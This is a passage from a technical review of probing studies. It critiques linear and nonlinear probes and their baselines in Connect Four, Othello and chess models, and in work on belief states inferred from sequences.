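Chance variation in training does not explain the gap between the probes. Results for the three models in each setting usually differed by about 1% or less, and each probe was trained on about 543,000 positions, roughly twice the number of weights in the nonlinear probe.

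Most of the nonlinear probes' improvement came between layers 1 and 2. In the models trained on coordinates, that step accounts for about 80% of the fall in error for Q-values and over 90% for search values. Error fell more slowly across layers in the models trained on columns. A column number does not give the row, so a model has to count the earlier discs in that column to find it. By layer 8, the nonlinear probes' error for search values was almost the same under both codings.

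### A noise baseline that is easy to beat

Chen and colleagues take the large difference between the trained probes and the noise probes as strong evidence that the activations represent the values. For the noise probes, they drew each of the 512 inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. They expected even these probes to be able to learn the average of the targets, but a linear probe without a constant term cannot do so, because any weighted sum of zero-mean noise averages zero. Such a probe does best by predicting 0 for every column, which gives an error equal to the average squared value, E[v²]. Predicting the average would give an error equal to the variance, E[v²] − (E[v])², which is smaller unless the average is 0.

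Real activations generally do not have mean zero, so a linear probe trained on them can produce a constant even without a constant term. Part of its advantage over noise therefore comes from predicting the average.

For the search values, we can calculate a minimum for this part. The reported error of 1.41 from predicting 0 is probably a sum over the seven columns, because the values lie between 0 and 1 and an average over the columns could not exceed 1. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the seven column averages must add up to at least 1.41, and their squares to at least 1.41² ÷ 7 ≈ 0.28. Guessing each column's average instead of 0 would therefore reduce the error by at least 0.28, to 1.13 or less.

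The true figure is probably far lower. At layer 1 the linear error was 0.042 under both codings, and the best-move results below suggest that these probes gave nearly the same answer for every position. If so, a constant guess would have an error of about 0.042. Relative to that baseline, the final errors with coordinates, 0.027 for the linear probe and 0.019 for the nonlinear one, correspond to R² values of roughly 0.35 and 0.55. Both probes would seem to explain about 98% or more if noise were the baseline. These R² values are inferred, since the paper does not report the variance of the move values.

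With noise as input, the nonlinear probe had a lower error on Q-values than the linear probe (1,225 against 1,307). ReLU never gives a negative output, so a sum over many hidden units can approximate a constant even when the inputs are noise. No probe can use noise to do better than guessing the average Q-value, so that guess would have an error of 1,225 or lower, but the reported figures do not show how much lower.

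### Stored values or a stored board

The paper reports no results for an untrained network or for probes that take the board as input. A board baseline matters most for the nonlinear probes. Probes can recover the board from the activations of transformers trained on Othello moves, and the same may well be true of the Connect Four models. The players' network calculated Q-values from the board in only a few layers. A probe with 512 hidden units might learn to approximate that calculation, and its score would then be evidence of a stored board rather than stored values.

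Even the zeros for full columns could produce a gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Suppose an activation holds the number of discs n in a column, with every value from 0 to 6 equally likely. The best linear probe on that activation explains only 37.5% of the variance in whether the column is full, while a nonlinear probe with a single hidden unit, ReLU(n − 5), predicts it exactly. A nonlinear probe could therefore do better by using the disc count alone, without any information about how good a move is. Scoring the probes only on legal moves would remove this effect.

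The changes in probe error across layers are at least as consistent with the model storing the board as with it storing values. For Q-values from coordinates, the gap between linear and nonlinear error was 132 at layer 2 and stayed between 138 and 141 after that. If the model were converting the values into a form its linear output map could use, the gap should have shrunk towards the last layer. It did shrink for search values in the models trained on columns, from 0.0092 at layer 4 to 0.0066 at layer 8, but most of it remained. If the model stored a complete board by layer 2 or soon after, a nonlinear probe would keep its advantage through the later layers.

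A model also gains little from representing all seven values. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) calls a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor does not compute it. Adding 0.2 to all seven values does not change which move has the highest value, so the overall level of the values is useless, or nearly so. Chen and colleagues reason that a model that represents the values has captured the process generating the moves, because the values determine the players' choices. But a model can also predict the choices without representing the values. Probing for each move's value minus the average value of the legal moves would be closer to what the task requires.

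Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* how much a board baseline can change a result. They trained an image generator, not a sequence model, to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard, then used linear probes to predict which squares the opponent's reply would involve.

| Input to the probe | Average precision (%) |
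|---|---|
| Chance | 2.7 |
| Description of the board | 32.1 |
| Features of the model before chess training | 39.2 |
| Description of the board and the correct first move | 40.9 |
| Features of the trained model | 47.8 |

The trained model's features seem to add 45 points over chance, but they add only 7 over the best baseline (95% interval 6.0 to 7.9). That 7-point gain is good evidence that the model represents something about the reply.

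Two chess studies also probed an untrained network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) probed for the squares of future moves and found that even the untrained network did notably well on the first two. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* probed a 270-million-parameter chess transformer for pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing its king. A linear probe scored well above baselines using the board, an untrained model and random labels, so this network seems to have made pins easier to read.

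Simple hand-made features are another useful baseline. Poesia and Sampaio (2025) point out in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* that a shallow decision tree can predict chess results clearly better than chance from the difference in material alone. The equivalent in Connect Four might be the number of open lines of three.

The size of the gap between linear and nonlinear probes also depends on the target. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed models of Breakout and Pong for the current game state and found that nonlinear probes gained at most 0.06 over linear ones. Unlike the current state, a move's value depends on what could follow.

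Some of the error in Connect Four may be impossible for any probe to remove. The nine pairs of Q-learning players learned different Q-values, and the pair can't be identified from a transcript, so identical move lists can have different targets. Search values contain random error from the rollouts. An exact solver would avoid both problems. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses one that gives the outcome of any position under best play and the number of moves needed to reach it. Probing for both the players' values and the solver's values would help show whether a model had learned about its players or only about the game.

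### Why the best-move score gets worse

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the column with the highest predicted value was the one with the highest true value. The table gives the percentage of positions where the two columns differed.

| Values and coding | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values, coordinates | Linear | 38.9 | 40.7 | 46.5 | 47.4 | 82.6 |
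| Q-values, coordinates | Nonlinear | 34.9 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 57.0 |
| Q-values, columns | Linear | 34.9 | 37.9 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 82.6 |
| Q-values, columns | Nonlinear | 30.1 | 36.8 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 57.0 |
| Search values, coordinates | Linear | 3.46 | 7.33 | 7.89 | 9.59 | 81.8 |
| Search values, coordinates | Nonlinear | 3.46 | 3.66 | 4.06 | 4.37 | 82.8 |
| Search values, columns | Linear | 3.46 | 3.47 | 3.75 | 6.78 | 81.8 |
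| Search values, columns | Nonlinear | 3.46 | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.86 | 82.8 |

All the trained probes beat noise, which Chen and colleagues take as further evidence for their conclusion. But the score mostly worsens with depth, while the squared error improves.

For search values, the layer-1 error was 3.46% for both types of probe and both codings, and it was nearly identical across separately trained models. Probes that always ranked the same column first would produce this pattern. If that happened, one column was best in 96.5% of the test positions, and no deeper probe in the table did better than always choosing that column.

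Such a high share seems inconsistent with the rules. A column holds six discs and a game lasts at least seven moves, so no column can receive more than 86% of a game's moves. Either the sampled positions were unusual, or the recorded values or the score differ from the paper's description. The best-move results for search values are therefore weak evidence about the models.

The noise baseline for Q-values is also misleading. The nonlinear noise probe identified the best column 43% of the time. Since noise carries no information, a single column must have been best in roughly 43% of positions or more. The nonlinear probe at layer 8, with coordinates, was right 54.5% of the time. That is a much smaller improvement over 43% than over the linear noise probe's 17%.

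The two measures can disagree because squared error counts all seven columns equally, while the best-move score depends only on which column has the highest predicted value. In the seven-move example from Chen and colleagues, the prediction with the lower squared error swaps the top two moves. The other prediction keeps them in order but gives a lower-ranked move a value that is far too low.

A more accurate probe can do worse on the best-move score even if it makes no fitting error. An invented example has two moves, A and B, and two types of position.

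| Type of position | Share of positions | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2, usual case | 40% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2, rare case | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A probe that always predicts the overall averages, 0.55 for A and 0.47 for B, picks A every time and is right in 90% of positions. A probe that distinguishes the two types, but not the two cases of type 2, predicts 0.5 for A and 0.54 for B in type 2. This lowers the squared error, summed over both moves, from 0.024 to 0.016, but the probe now picks B throughout type 2 and is right in only 60% of positions. The best-move score can therefore fall even as the activations contain more and more information about the best move.

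Chen and colleagues suggest rank-biased overlap as a compromise. This measure compares the true and predicted rankings over their top one, top two, top three moves and so on, and a setting p between 0 and 1 controls how quickly the weights fall as more moves are included. It would not remove the need to choose. In the seven-move example, it gives a higher score to the prediction that names the right move at every value of p, because the other prediction's mistake is at the top.

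### Reading the best move directly

A probe trained to predict the best move would measure that information more directly than one trained on squared error. In a similar study, Davis and Sukthankar (2024) found that early layers of a GPT-2 model trained on chess games were already very successful at predicting the moves its last layer ranked highly.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the output stage of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, to its intermediate layers. Leela's transformer takes a board as input, not a list of moves. In a tournament between the layers, playing strength rose from a rating of 351 at the input to 2,268 at the output, the opposite of the trend in Connect Four. But in 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. In 97.0% of these, Leela's separate value output rated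 the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose, so a network's choice of move can conflict with its own value estimates. However, Leela produced those ratings by evaluating the later positions separately, so they do not show that its activations for the original position contained the ratings.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, trained what amounts to a linear probe for the best move by retraining only the final linear layer of Maia-2, a chess transformer that imitates human players of a chosen rating. They studied positions where the model blunders at low ratings but plays the best move at high ones. Retraining raised best-move accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats and king safety, stayed near 96% accuracy at every rating.

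The best move was therefore linearly readable even when Maia-2 played a blunder. However, Jiao and colleagues made the test easier by choosing positions that Maia-2 could solve when set to a higher rating, and by training a separate layer for each concept. These layers lost much of their advantage on positions involving other concepts.

### Win probability in poker

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style model on more than two million simulated poker hands. They then probed it for equity, a player's chance of winning, with only that player's private cards visible. A nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with equity estimates from simulations, which corresponds to about 35% of the variance. The signal was strongest in the first few layers and weakened with depth.

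The probe's score peaks near the input. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token, but we would also expect this peak if the probe were computing equity from the cards. The paper's results can't distinguish between these explanations because it reports no linear probe score for equity and no baseline from the cards or an untrained network.

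Its results for hand rank, such as a pair or three of a kind, raise the same problem. A linear probe reached about 80% accuracy and a nonlinear one about 98%. Two cards form a pair if their ranks match, and a weighted sum of separate card features cannot generally compute a match. A nonlinear probe can, so it might have scored higher because it compared cards that the model had merely stored.

Kamel and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect linear readability. Let b(s) be the probability, given the cards and bets so far, that the hidden state of the game is s. The chance of a future event F is then

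Pr(F) = Σₛ b(s) Pr(F | s),

which is a weighted sum of the beliefs b(s). A linear probe could therefore read it from any activation that held all the beliefs as coordinates. But a model may hold them in another form. With two possible states, it could store the log-odds η, which are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The probability is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η)), which rises from 0.50 to 0.88 as η goes from 0 to 2, but only to 0.98 as η goes from 2 to 4. A linear probe would read the log-odds exactly and the probability only approximately, so the size of the gap can depend on the scale a researcher chooses for the target.

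## Models trained on Othello games: how the target is described

The gap between linear and nonlinear probes of Connect Four values could be due partly to how Chen and colleagues described the target. Othello provides a well-known precedent. The probes there targeted the board position rather than the value of a move, but in the first results linear probes also did poorly and nonlinear ones did well. A second group then relabelled the same positions, and a linear probe became more accurate than a nonlinear one.

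### The original gap

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show who currently holds a square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT, an 8-layer transformer with 512 numbers per activation, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the sequence of squares played. It ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A model trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain this accuracy.

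The probes were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares they got wrong.

| Network | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Linear | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Untrained | Nonlinear | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Trained | Linear | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
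| Trained | Nonlinear | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board is nonlinear "in an essential way". Their untrained network is a much better control than the random numbers in the Connect Four study. The same nonlinear probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to the untrained network, so it could not recover the board from the information about the moves that a random network preserves.

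An error of 26% is also about what a probe would get if it identified every empty square but chose the colour of each disc at random. Discs occupy 53% of squares on average, and the probe would get half of these wrong, for an error of about 26.5%. The linear probes of the trained network were only 3 to 6 percentage points better than this.

To test whether the model uses the board that the nonlinear probe finds, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activation x in small steps that reduced the probe's error on the altered board B′:

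x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p is the probe, L its error and α the step size. They did this at the last token, starting at layer 4 and repeating it after each later layer. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrong moves as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the intervention to 0.12. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

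### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same trained model with different labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of squares classified correctly, with layers numbered from 0.

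| Labels | Probe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 63.4 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

At layer 6, the nonlinear probe for colours beat the linear one by 23.9 points. A linear probe with the new labels outperformed both.

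The rows may be offset by one layer. The first two scores for colours are close to the 61.8% from guessing each square's most common state at each move number, as if those probes had read the input vectors before the first layer. The 90.9% score cannot come from the input vectors, because a linear probe of them could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since the linear score for colours doesn't exceed 75% at any layer.

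Nanda and colleagues also report that a linear probe of an untrained network is only 34% to 37% accurate. Always guessing "empty" would be right about 47% of the time, so something probably went wrong in training or scoring the probe. The untrained network in the original study is a better comparison.

The relabelling works because a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. Here, +1 stands for "mine", for black to move and for a black disc, and −1 stands for their opposites.

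| Owner of the disc | Black to move (+1) | White to move (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (+1) | Black (+1) | White (−1) |
| Yours (−1) | White (−1) | Black (+1) |

Colour is the product of owner and turn, so a linear probe cannot read it from an activation that holds the two as separate coordinates, just as it could not read ab in the first section. It can still find the empty squares, and guessing the other squares' colours at random then gives an accuracy of about 73.5%, close to the 75% at which the linear probe plateaued. A nonlinear probe can multiply owner by turn. A pair of linear probes could also recover colour if one were trained only on black's turns and the other only on white's, because the turn is then constant for each.

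This explanation holds only if the activations also encode whose turn it is. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) trained a similar model and found that a linear probe could read the next player's colour with over 99% accuracy. Predicting the colour is slightly harder than telling odd moves from even ones, because a player with no legal move has to pass. When Baldwin reversed the encoded turn after layer 1, the board that the probes recovered changed to the other player's point of view over the next few layers, with some mistakes. The model therefore seems to use the turn to determine who owns each disc.

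Nanda and colleagues label black as "mine" on every odd move, which is wrong after a single pass. They report that their probes become less accurate near the end of the game but do not know why. Passes are most common then, so wrong labels may be part of the reason.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues just added a multiple of a probe direction to the activation at each layer:

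x′ = x + αd,

where d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. After changing a disc's owner, the model made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 without an intervention. After removing a disc, it made 0.02, compared with 0.11 and 2.73. Both probes had therefore found information that the model uses, and the linear one described it in a simpler form.

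### What the linear board probes recover

A probe could still score well on the board mostly by recovering who placed each disc, which is the easy part of the task. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this with a baseline that records who played where but never flips any discs. The baseline gave the right colour on 80% of squares and the right owner on 81%. The linear probe for colours scored 74%, below its baseline. The linear probe for owners scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, so it does recover the effect of captures.

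Garg's nonlinear probe for colours covered only 45% of that distance, which implies an accuracy of about 89%, compared with 98% in the original study. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes can therefore depend heavily on how well the nonlinear probe is trained.

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these directions share a structure. Their probe scores square s and state c by

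score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c,

where rₛ is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the state, and B is a matrix that the probe computes linearly from the activation. For any given square and state, the score is still a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so this is a linear probe with restricted weights. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304. A general-purpose compression of the ordinary probe to about the same size reached only 85%.

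The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. This fell to 24% when the researchers replaced OthelloGPT's activations with random codes for the same boards, so the probe's design and the statistics of the game account for only some of the structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that the model uses this factorisation, and they point out that researchers must know what structure to look for before fitting such a probe.

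The probe's directions for different squares also overlap. In one of Baldwin's examples, an intervention to change the disc on A1 should have had no effect on the legal moves. According to the probe, it also changed B2, and the model then gave a legal move a low probability. The model may store the two squares in overlapping directions, or the probe may rely on information about B2 to predict A1, since the two are correlated in real games.

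Later layers combine the states of squares nonlinearly. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted small decision trees to predict each MLP neuron's activity from the latest move and the label of each square (mine, yours or empty). In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed in a line by one labelled yours and then one labelled mine.

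The researchers then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern did. The incomplete effect suggests that the model has other ways of finding legal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that linear probes after layer 5 can separate legal moves from illegal ones. Legality depends on combinations of squares, so a linear probe can read it there only because the network has already done much of the computation.

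Linear probes for mine, yours and empty also work on models trained on variants of Othello with different rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that they are less accurate in early layers and in models trained on more than one variant. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* describes "myopic" training, which removes the incentive for activations at one move to help with predictions at later moves. Probes recovered the board much less well from an Othello model trained this way. That model was also worse at predicting moves, so the probes may have done worse because the model was trained less well overall.

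Evidence from chess is less favourable. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) had an opponent choose legal moves that maximised the error of a linear board probe. If the chess models relied on the board that the probe recovers, these moves should have caused more illegal replies than random moves. They caused fewer in three models trained to predict the next token in random games, where the opponent forced an illegal reply in 54% to 89% of games, compared with 67% to 95% for random moves.

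Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state decoded by their probes plays no causal role in most of their models. Their test is indirect, because a probe can decode a position incorrectly even when the model handles it correctly. They also probe only the last layer, where a model may have finished using the board state.

### How far the lesson extends

The gap between linear and nonlinear probes depends on both the activation and how the target is described. Changing "black" to "mine" changes what the probe has to output, but not how much information the activation contains, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two. The Othello gap lasted through the final layer, so a gap that persists across layers is not evidence that the network lacks a linear form of the information.

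One successful relabelling does not show that every gap can be explained this way. A linear description always exists trivially, because for any direction v, a linear probe can read v·h exactly from the activation h. But that quantity may mean nothing to a researcher. In the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, for example, a linear probe could read the weighted mixture of several symbols exactly, but the mixture does not usefully describe any one symbol.

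A new description is more convincing if researchers can define it without looking at the activations, as they can define "mine" from the rules of Othello. It should also work on held-out games and predict the effects of interventions. Even then, more than one description may be reasonable. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

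There is no general method for finding a better description of the target. According to Baldwin, the idea for the Othello labels came from studying individual neurons. The model's attention heads provided a similar clue, since some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

Lee and Kondor's rank-1 quadratic probe could make part of this search more systematic. It multiplies two weighted sums, so for each square's colour it could learn the owner as one factor and whose turn it is as the other. If the same factor appeared for all 64 squares, that would strongly suggest that the colours depend on a shared variable. This would work only for gaps that come from a simple product.

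### Other descriptions of Connect Four values

Chen and colleagues already described Connect Four values relative to the player about to move, so a high recorded value is always good for that player. Describing every value from the first player's point of view would probably make the gap larger. A win rate of 0.8 for the second player would become 0.2, so its difference from 0.5 would change sign with the turn, and the target would again be a product.

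Whose turn it is could still explain some of the gap. The two Q-learning players in each pair had separate networks, which may have used different scales or offsets for their values. A single linear probe cannot change its weights depending on who is moving. Training a separate linear probe on each player's turns would show how much this matters.

Subtracting the average value of the legal moves, as suggested earlier, would make sense if the models represent only the differences between moves. Suppose two moves have values v₁ and v₂, and the activation holds d = v₁ − v₂ but nothing about their average. Subtracting the average from each value leaves d/2 and −d/2, which a linear probe can read exactly. Researchers could look for this without training new probes by subtracting the average from both the true values and the existing predictions, then comparing the errors again.

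Describing values relative to the best move is riskier. Subtracting the higher of the two values from both makes the first move's new value d when d is negative and 0 otherwise. This is not a linear function of d, so it can create a gap between linear and nonlinear probes where there was none. If d follows a normal distribution with mean 0, a linear probe that recovers d perfectly explains only 73% of the variance in this target. For search values, the log-odds of winning would be another reasonable choice.

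Chen and colleagues used the raw values, and no published study appears to have tested any of these alternatives on their models. There is also less reason to expect a similar result than there was in Othello. The nonlinear probe in Othello was right on more than 98% of squares, so the activations contained almost the whole board in some form. In Connect Four, the best probe of search values explained only about half of the variance, and the models may not represent the rest.

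## Hidden tasks, goals and opponents inferred from a sequence

The moves of an Othello game determine the position, so a board probe has one right answer at every token. Many task parameters are less certain, because a short sequence may fit two sets of rules, several goals or more than one type of opponent. A learner can then at best assign a probability to each possibility.

### Belief states and a two-task example

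A belief state is the list of those probabilities, one for each possible task τ, given everything observed so far. After a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives

new b(τ) = b(τ) Pr(o | τ) ÷ Σ b(τ′) Pr(o | τ′),

where the sum runs over all possible tasks τ′.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) gives language models an example in which an opponent of one of two types chooses between moves A and B in every round. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63. Each A multiplies the odds of type 2 by 0.63 ÷ 0.28 = 2.25, adding 0.81 to the log odds. Each B multiplies the odds by 0.37 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 0.51, subtracting 0.67 from the log odds.

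| Opponent's move | Log-odds of type 2 | Probability of type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| A | 1.62 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| A | 1.77 | 0.85 |

A probe can be trained to predict either the true type or the belief, and the best possible score depends on which. An ideal observer always gets the belief exactly right, but after eight rounds it would name the true type in only about 85% of games. A probe that scores 80% on the true type may therefore be close to the best possible score.

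The log-odds here are 0.81 times the number of As minus 0.67 times the number of Bs. A linear probe can compute this weighted sum from any activation that holds the two counts, so a good score would not show that the network had done any inference. If the two strategies change from game to game, the weights change too, and the probe would have to multiply the counts by numbers that depend on the prompt, which no linear probe can do. A high linear probe score is then much better evidence that the network computed the log-odds itself.

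### Which set of rules is in force

The main model in *MetaOthello* is an 8-layer transformer trained on 40 million games. Half are standard Othello, and half are a variant called NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two end discs of a trapped line. The model's input never includes a label for the game, and many move sequences are legal in both.

All moves are random choices among the legal ones, so the researchers could calculate the exact belief. Suppose a player has 10 legal moves under standard rules and 8 under NoMidFlip. A move legal under both has probability 1/10 under standard rules and 1/8 under NoMidFlip, so it multiplies the odds of NoMidFlip by 1.25. A move legal under only one set of rules shows which set is in use. How much each move changes the odds depends on the boards that the two sets of rules produce, so a weighted sum of the moves cannot track the belief in general.

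The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to predict this exact belief, and compared it with a baseline linear probe of the raw moves, each labelled with its move number. In layers 1 to 4, the probes did no better than the baseline. In layers 5 to 8 they scored about 90%, meaning the predicted probability was off by about 0.10 on average. The gain over the baseline matters more than the score itself, because a constant guess of 0.5 also scores well whenever the evidence is balanced.

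Other measurements help to explain the rise. The MLP in layer 4 amplified a faint signal about the game roughly fivefold, and attention in layer 5 then made the largest single contribution. The MLP's output distinguished the two games mainly on squares where their rules implied different discs, so the linear probe seems to read a quantity that the network computed by comparing the two possible boards. Adding the probe's direction for NoMidFlip at layer 5 shifted the model's moves towards that game, but adding it at other layers had little effect. The researchers trained each model only once and did not try nonlinear probes.

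### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a linear map could recover a whole belief state. They generated data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. If T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, then seeing x changes the belief η, written as a row of probabilities, to

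η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues' first process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. They fitted a linear regression, with a constant, to predict the three probabilities from the transformer's 64-dimensional last-layer activation. The predictions reproduced the fractal.

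The result held up when the regression was fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, as it would if it always predicted the average. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

However, beliefs in Mess3 closely match the probabilities of the next token. The model has to output those probabilities, so a probe might succeed by reading the next-token prediction. The second process, Random-Random-XOR, avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that the first random bit is next and one who knows that the second is next have different beliefs, but both expect 0 and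 1 with equal probability.

For this process, Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs from the last layer alone, but they could when they ran the regression on the concatenated activations from all layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions, so the probe recovered more than the model's next-token predictions.

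The linear probe failed at the last layer because the final activation goes only to the output map, while later tokens can use activations from earlier layers through attention. The network can therefore discard anything from the final activation that does not affect the next token. A linear probe of the last layer alone would have suggested that the model did not represent these beliefs, or represented them nonlinearly. However, the joined activations give the probe many more inputs, and success with them does not show that any one layer holds the whole belief.

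### Hidden subgoals and the memory of a task

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) probes for the goal behind an agent's moves. The agent walks around a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls, and must visit certain colours in order. Each of the four subgoals is a pair of colours to visit one after the other. A 6-layer transformer learned to predict the agent's next move and next observation without being told the subgoal.

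Linear classifiers identified the current subgoal from one activation with an accuracy that rose from about 30% in early layers to about 50% roughly midway through the network, averaged over ten trained models. The probability given to the correct subgoal also grew as the agent walked towards it, as expected if the network accumulates evidence. In models trained for more than 100,000 steps, accuracy fell again near the output, which would fit the explanation for Random-Random-XOR.

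The 25% accuracy of random guessing is too weak a baseline. The 16 training tasks each consist of three subgoals, and a given subgoal is only ever followed by one of two others. Someone who knew only which subgoal the agent had just finished could therefore guess the next one correctly half the time. If the three subgoals take equally long and the probe's data come from these tasks, this strategy is right about 42% of the time (25% for the first subgoal and 50% for the other two). Some of the rise to 50% may therefore reflect memory of the previous subgoal rather than inference from the agent's current path.

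The best possible score is also well below 100%, because the first few steps after a subgoal often fit several destinations. Comparison with an exact Bayesian observer, like the one in MetaOthello, would show how much of the remaining 50% any probe could recover. Without it, we can't tell from the score whether a linear probe is missing anything. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that decoding stayed strong up to the last layer, while linear changes to the activations controlled the agent's behaviour best near the middle, so the best layer for probing need not be the best for intervening.

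Behaviour alone can provide evidence about task memory. In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) studied agents that train on many related tasks and then have to work out which one they face. The agents use an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries memory from step to step. In one environment, one of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none, and the agent gets ten pulls.

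Alver and Precup compared two agents on lever-pulling tasks. The ordinary agent, RL², kept its memory between pulls. They erased the memory of the other agent, RL¹, after every pull, but gave it the identity of the task from the second pull on. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then always chose the right lever, for an average reward of 9.5. In a second environment, a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched for the goal once and then went straight to it. Alver and Precup conclude that RL²'s memory acts as a belief state about the task.

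The comparison supports the claim that the memory carries the task's identity, but it used no probes, so it leaves open whether a linear probe could decode that information. It also tests only the simplest kind of belief. One pull reveals the task, so the probability of each task is always 0, 0.5 or 1, and an agent could succeed by remembering which lever paid. Levers that pay out with probabilities such as 0.28 and 0.63 would require the agent to weigh evidence over many pulls.

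### Opponents in language models' games

Sobotka and colleagues looked for this kind of inference in three pretrained language models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The models played repeated two-move games described in text. The researchers trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, and used a validation set to select the layer. They compared the probes with random guesses, with the most common or average answer, and with the models' own answers when asked.

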